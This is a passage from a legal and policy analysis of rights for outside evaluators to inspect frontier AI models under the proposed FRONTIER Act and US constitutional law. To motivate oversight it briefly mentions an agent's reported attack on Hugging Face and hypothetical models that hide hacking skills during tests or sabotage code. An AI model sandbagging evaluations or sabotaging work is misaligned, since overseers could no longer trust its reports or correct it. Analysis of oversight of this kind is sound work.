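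The verifier could refer the refusal to the US Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who had signed up to receive referrals. Any of them could sue, but the verifier could not. This is better than relying on one federal official, who may not want to sue a company the administration likes. But a federal suit over the same violation would block new state suits and pause existing ones, so a reluctant Attorney General could hold up the states by filing a case and pursuing it slowly.

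Refusing access would not by itself stop the company from using the model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and, as in the EU, the company might be withholding the evidence of that risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination but would last at most 45 days.

The suspension power would also replace any informal power to restrict models over an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the Trump administration has been "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). Under the bill, officials, including the President, could restrict a model over such a risk only by following a set procedure, with written reasons and court review once an order became final.

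### Who would receive the reports

A verifier would send its full report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The report would have to describe any significant limit on the verifier's access. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with an explanation of what kind of material it had removed and why.

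Federal and participating state officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The verifier could not bring a challenge, although it would know best what was missing. The bill also gives the verifier no right to publish anything. Journalists could not obtain the full report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts the report from such requests.

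The rules on who can see compliance audit reports are unclear. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the redacted report. Another requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Together, the clauses seem to give the full report to the Under Secretary but not to the Attorney General, who would have to bring any enforcement case.

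The bill would more clearly improve incident reporting. A company would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would very probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. The Under Secretary could then order an assessment by a licensed verifier, who could ask for the logs. But the 72 hours would start only once the company had good reason to believe an incident had happened, and OpenAI was slow to trace the attack to its own models.

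### The earlier draft and other federal bills

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Under the draft, licensed verifiers would have reported to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Obernolte's office, describes their access only as "sufficient". The draft would also have had GAO audit the security measures protecting model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act limits GAO's role to a yearly report on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

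The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the draft and never advanced the original version. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five co-sponsors, two Republicans and three Democrats. It went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee passed a separate Obernolte bill on 25 June, which would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent basis in law.

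Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a very different approach in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that developers would have to go through before putting their models on the market. They would have to hand over weights, code and training data on request. That wording leaves much less room for dispute than "systems" does, but the government would then hold copies of the weights, which thieves could also target.

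The table compares the main measures by the six parts of an access right.

| | California and New York | Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | No outside evaluator | Auditor the company hires | Licensed verifier the company hires | Auditor the company hires | Licensed verifier the company hires |
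| Scope | Public documents | Materials needed for the audit | "Sufficient" company materials | Records, staff and systems | Records, staff and systems |
| Demand | None | Yearly audit from 2028 | Two audits a year | "Timely" access, yearly audit | "Timely" access on request |
| Exceptions | Companies can redact | Company's security and confidentiality rules | Whatever goes beyond "sufficient" | Company's security rules | Narrow security rules |
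| Enforcement | No access to enforce | State Attorney General, up to $3 million | Civil penalties and court orders | Up to $1 million a day and court orders | Up to $1 million a day and court orders |
| Publication | Company publishes its own account | Company publishes a redacted report | Report goes to the federal centre | Company publishes a redacted report | Full report to the Under Secretary, redacted one to the public |

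### Supporters, critics and the override of state law

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints for federal legislation. Illinois legislators amended the state's audit bill to protect proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

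In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal yet, though it still wanted changes. The institute might gain work from the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because verifiers could update their methods without Congress having to write technical standards into law.

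Other groups doubt that private verifiers are ready. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology raised the same issue about OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), noting that with so few labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent. The small number of labs makes this argument persuasive, but it depends on the government having an independent office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for creating its regulator in a single line of the definitions. That line lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary.

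The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes benefits of outside assessment, such as fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. It argues that effective assessments require careful regulatory design and also better science, because tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build.

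The fiercest dispute is over state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats quickly objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal proposal yet for frontier AI safety but harmful overall because it would have overridden so many state laws.

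The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower, covering only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risks. But it has no end date. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises both the override and the Act's lack of a channel for whistleblowers. The override is also unclearly worded. It stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a law already enacted is not new.

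In the short term, evaluators seem likely to gain more than they lose. They would gain a federal right with daily penalties and a regulator who reads the full report, and might lose an Illinois audit that has neither. But if companies later found a way around the federal right, no state could pass a better one, and Congress could be slow to amend it. Congress took more than five years to fix GAO's access to a single database.

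### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Attorneys general and private litigants can already force AI companies to produce records. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and state law lets him subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath before filing a lawsuit. OpenAI's agreement with METR does not bind him, so he could ask about May, the company's safeguards and what managers knew. He could also hire technical experts to read the logs.

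An attorney general investigates possible breaches of the law, but an AI agent can behave alarmingly without its developer having broken any law. A company can also ask a court to narrow a subpoena that goes too far beyond the suspected breach. A subpoena mainly produces existing records and does not normally let an expert rerun the agent. What investigators learn may stay confidential unless the case goes to court, and many cases settle first.

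In a private lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Federal rules let a party inspect, copy and test electronic material if the request is proportionate to the case. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. In November 2025 the judge ordered it to hand over 20 million of them with users' identities removed.

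That order shows that a court can make an AI company produce logs despite privacy objections. But it came almost two years after the case began, and the newspaper was looking for copies of its articles, not dangerous behaviour. Courts usually limit who may see such material and what they may do with it, so an expert who noticed a safety problem in the logs might not be allowed to report it.

Getting evidence through a lawsuit also requires someone who can sue. Hugging Face had the most obvious complaint about the July attack, but OpenAI said the two companies were working together on a fuller account of it. A company's duty to preserve evidence generally begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. By then, its systems may have deleted the logs.

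Suppose a model has learned to hide its hacking skills during tests but has not yet attacked anyone. Nobody has a loss to sue over, and an attorney general has no obvious breach to investigate. A verifier with regular access could fine-tune the model, find the hidden skills and warn the regulator before the company released the model.

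## Constitutional and trade secret objections in US courts

On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering topics such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. An access right would require far more disclosure. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, forces it to speak and is too vague. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

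A company ordered to open its weights and logs could repeat the first two arguments. It could also object that the order is an unreasonable search, that it gives government power to private parties, or that some of the records are legally privileged. Most of these objections are weaker if the company has agreed to access in a government contract.

### Searches

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. Courts apply it leniently when an agency asks for records and more strictly when the agency wants to enter the building.

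The leading case on records is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court said such a demand is lawful if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency can investigate without suspecting anyone, "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

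The institute could therefore demand logs before any agent had escaped. The company's best objection is that the demand is too broad, since "all logs" might cover billions of conversations. But courts expect companies to bear some inconvenience, and they usually narrow an excessive demand instead of cancelling it.

Different rules apply when an agency wants to enter a company's premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let a workplace safety inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed one. The Court also made the warrant easy to get. The agency can show either specific evidence of a violation or that it chose the business under a neutral plan. An institute that tests every large developer once a year should meet that standard, but if it picked a company because a politician disliked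 it, it would need specific evidence of a violation.

Inspectors can sometimes enter a "closely regulated" business without a warrant. The Supreme Court set three conditions for this in *New York v. Burger* (1987): the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit inspections clearly enough to substitute for a warrant. By 2015 the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards.

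An AI company would argue that an industry with so few rules doesn't count as closely regulated. The institute could cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case in which the Court said that a long history of regulation can't be the only test. Otherwise, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant. The argument is reasonable for AI, but the institute would be unwise to depend on it when a warrant is so easy to get.

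The company must also have a chance to contest a demand for records before the government punishes it for refusing. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to police on request, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because owners couldn't first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the request. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day would be most vulnerable to this objection if it kept growing while a judge considered a reasonable challenge.

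The institute need not lose evidence during that delay. The Court noted in *Patel* that police who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing. The equivalent for AI would be an immediate order to preserve the logs, with the dispute over who may read them settled later.

A legislature can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by assigning inspections to a nonprofit instead of a government inspector. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

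### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of an unreleased model easily fit this definition. A transcript of an agent breaking into a hospital's network fits it less well, because trade secret law doesn't protect information just because its release would embarrass the company. Parts of the transcript might still qualify if they reveal how the company built the agent.

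The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confidential data to get its pesticides registered, and objected to the agency's disclosing them. The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law had said when Monsanto submitted the data:

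| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The EPA had to keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

The government created the problem in the middle period by promising secrecy. If an AI law promised to keep every record secret, and Congress later let the institute publish old ones, the companies could ask for compensation. A safer law would state from the start what the institute may publish. The 1978 amendments let the EPA publish safety data but exempted information such as manufacturing processes. An AI law could similarly allow publication of safety test results but not training methods.

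The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, relied on *Monsanto* in a case about drug prices. Oregon makes drug companies report information about large price increases, and may publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By December 2023 the companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had published none. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Koh (2025) rejected the argument that every such publication would be a taking. She reasoned that drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry and should expect that some disclosure may be required.

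In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the industry group PhRMA asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. It argues that this reasoning would leave any business in a regulated market without protection, and that selling a lawful product is not a favour for which the government can demand a company's secrets. It cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients. But the petition overstates the Oregon ruling, which left companies free to challenge a particular publication. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that the Supreme Court asked the federal government in June 2026 whether to take the case.

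AI companies have a better argument than drug companies that they expected their information to stay secret, because they built many of their models before any law required disclosure. In *Monsanto*, the Court found no taking when the law did not address disclosure, but it relied partly on the long history of regulating pesticides. No court has settled how that reasoning applies to AI.

xAI did not get far enough to test the point. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). But it also conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Judge Bernal criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency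 Law* (2026) reports. A company that described particular secrets to the judge under seal would do better.

Confidential inspection is much easier to defend than publication. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, but the secret keeps most of its value if an evaluator reads it in a secure room under a legal duty not to repeat it. A judge would probably still want penalties for leaks and conflict-of-interest rules.

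Requiring a company to host an evaluator on site could also be challenged as a taking of property. California once let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was automatically a taking, however little it cost the farmers. An embedded evaluator might be on site all year. But the Court preserved ordinary health and safety inspections, including those the government requires in return for a licence or permit. AI companies don't need a licence to release a model, so the government can't require access in return for one, and a visit under a warrant would be easier to defend than the permanent placement of a private evaluator.

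Even a company that proves a taking may not be able to keep the evaluators out. The usual remedy for a taking is money, and in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court refused to block the pesticide law because the company could sue for compensation. Legislators might still worry about how much compensation the government could owe.

### Speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. A compelled-speech objection is weak against most of what evaluators want, because a company that hands over existing records such as logs isn't writing anything new. The objection is stronger against a law that requires a company to write its own account of its AI's dangers.

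Courts use three main tests for such laws:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling purpose and the narrowest means of achieving it. Few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny, used for commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It covers factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service, which the government can require if it has a good reason and the burden isn't excessive.

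In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it also applied strict scrutiny to a law that made online businesses assess how their services might harm children. Both laws forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

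Oregon's drug law survived intermediate scrutiny even though it makes companies explain in writing why they raised a price. Koh distinguished these explanations from political or ideological opinions. Judge Carlos Bea dissented and would have applied strict scrutiny to the explanations, though he accepted the requirements to report plain facts such as prices and sales revenue. Koh also doubted that courts should presume that reports to the government are compelled speech, since thousands of ordinary laws require such reports, including those on tax returns. She left that question open because Oregon won either way.

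Suppose an AI law requires a company to state how likely its agent is to cause a catastrophe. The company would compare this to *NetChoice*, arguing that experts disagree bitterly about such risks and that the state is forcing it to take a side. The government would reply that whether an agent can break into a hospital's network is a technical question about a product. That reply is convincing for hacking, but it would be much less so if the company had to state whether a chatbot's answers harm democracy, because it would then be judging speech.

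The institute can largely avoid the problem by writing the risk assessment itself. It would still use the company's internal evaluations, but those already exist.

xAI's case concerns a different kind of demand, because AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly. Judge Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, since it helps people choose between AI products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on speech, but it needed to show that it was likely to. The evidence did not yet establish whether California could have achieved its aim with a narrower law.

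xAI appealed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, compared the summaries to an ingredient label and asked the court to use the *Zauderer* test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for a relaxed standard. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

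If xAI wins, companies will cite the ruling against access laws. It would be only partly relevant, because a company that lets an evaluator see its files in confidence isn't telling its customers anything. But confidentiality doesn't fully answer the First Amendment objection, because the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice* rejected California's argument that the amendment doesn't apply to confidential reports.

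### Private evaluators with public power

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. The Court objected that Congress had given private people power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a revised scheme in which private coal boards proposed prices and a federal commission made the decisions.

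In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund even though a private company does much of the work of running it, because the Federal Communications Commission supervises the company and makes the final decisions.

Horse racing is a closer comparison because it involves inspections. Congress let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for the sport. An appeals court objected in 2022 that the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules, so Congress gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court objected that the authority could still investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises and seek fines without the commission's approval. Two other appeals courts upheld the law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*.

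An AI law that let a nonprofit issue its own demands and impose its own fines would therefore face a serious constitutional risk. A nonprofit that tests a model and reports to an agency has much less power, and the objection is weak if the agency approves the inquiry, signs the demand, settles disputes and decides on penalties. The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this pattern, since its verifiers can only refer a refusal to an attorney general. An AI law should also bar evaluators who have a stake in a rival company, because that conflict of interest troubled the Court in the coal case.

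Closer agency supervision better protects the law against this objection, but it also makes evaluators more dependent on officials, who can refuse to approve an inquiry.

### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. A separate rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Courts generally assume that an agency's power to demand records does not override either protection unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

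A company could exploit attorney-client privilege by having its lawyers order the safety tests. Suppose the head of safety wants to know whether the company's AI agent sabotages code. Instead of asking an engineer, she asks the legal department, which tells the engineer to run the tests "for the purpose of giving legal advice". When an external evaluator asks for the results, the company claims they are privileged.

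Attorney-client privilege should not protect the evaluation results themselves. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. If an AI agent sabotaged 12 of 500 tasks, the transcripts would not become privileged because someone sent them to a lawyer. A memo from an engineer to the lawyer explaining what went wrong would be harder to obtain.

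Courts disagree about when to protect such memos. The appeals court in Washington, DC protects an internal investigation if legal advice was one of its significant purposes. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose, so a routine safety test would be harder to protect there.

After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Customers who sued the bank asked for Mandiant's report, and in 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. An AI law that required companies to test their models and keep the results could strengthen the argument for disclosure, because a company could then hardly claim that it ran those tests only to get legal advice.

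Some claims of privilege will be genuine, and a company may have a good reason not to waive the privilege even if it trusts the institute. In most courts, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a government agency loses the privilege against everyone else. People harmed by the agent could then demand the document in a lawsuit.

In 2006, Congress allowed banks to give privileged material to their regulators during supervision without losing the privilege against third parties (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)). The statute doesn't specify whether examiners can demand the material. Regulators have claimed that they can, and many banking lawyers disagree. An AI law should include the same protection and specify whether the institute can demand privileged material. It should also cover private experts working for the institute, since the banking statute refers only to government bodies.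 A state law might not be enough, because federal courts apply federal privilege rules in cases under federal law.

### One order with three demands

Suppose a federal AI law gives the institute power to inspect large developers. The institute orders a company to let it test an agent's weights on site for three weeks, with help from two specialists from a nonprofit. It also demands six months of logs and all internal evaluations. The company has 20 days to comply or ask a judge to change the order.

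The demand for logs should mostly succeed. If it covers everything the company's customers typed in six months, a judge would probably limit it to the agent's own activity and a sample of related conversations. Customers may also have their own privacy rights. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for records of a phone's location over several days, even though the phone company held them. Nobody knows whether courts will treat intimate conversations with a chatbot the same way.

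The institute should get a warrant for the on-site testing if the company refuses entry. The company's more interesting argument is that inspectors normally look at things, whereas the institute's inspectors want to run and retrain a model on the company's computers. The institute could reply that food and drug inspectors already take samples away for testing. The institute would be sensible to pay for the computing time, which could be expensive, and to delete the retrained copies afterwards.

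The company would have to produce the test results, transcripts and ordinary drafts, but could list the documents it considers privileged and let a judge examine them. Involving the specialists should cause little trouble if the institute signs the order and directs their work.

| Part of the order | Settled for businesses generally | Untested for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of logs | An agency can demand relevant records without suspecting a violation | How many customer conversations it can include |
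| On-site testing | A warrant can overcome a refusal of entry | Entry without a warrant, and retraining the model as part of an inspection |
| Internal evaluations | Facts don't become privileged when a lawyer receives them | When a safety test counts as legal advice |
| Help from a nonprofit | Private experts can assist an agency that makes the decisions | Whether they could issue or enforce demands themselves |
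| Publishing trade secrets afterwards | Breaking a legal promise of secrecy can be a taking | Whether AI companies could expect secrecy without a promise |
| A written risk opinion, if the institute added one | Forced political opinions face strict scrutiny | Whether an opinion on catastrophic risk counts as political |

The company might still gain time by suing. Judge Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, so California could enforce it throughout the first eleven months of xAI's lawsuit. But a judge might be more willing to pause this order, because showing an evaluator a training method can't be undone. The institute could reduce the risk of a pause by first requesting the agent's transcripts, which reveal the least about how the company trains its models, and waiting to request the weights until the judge has ruled.
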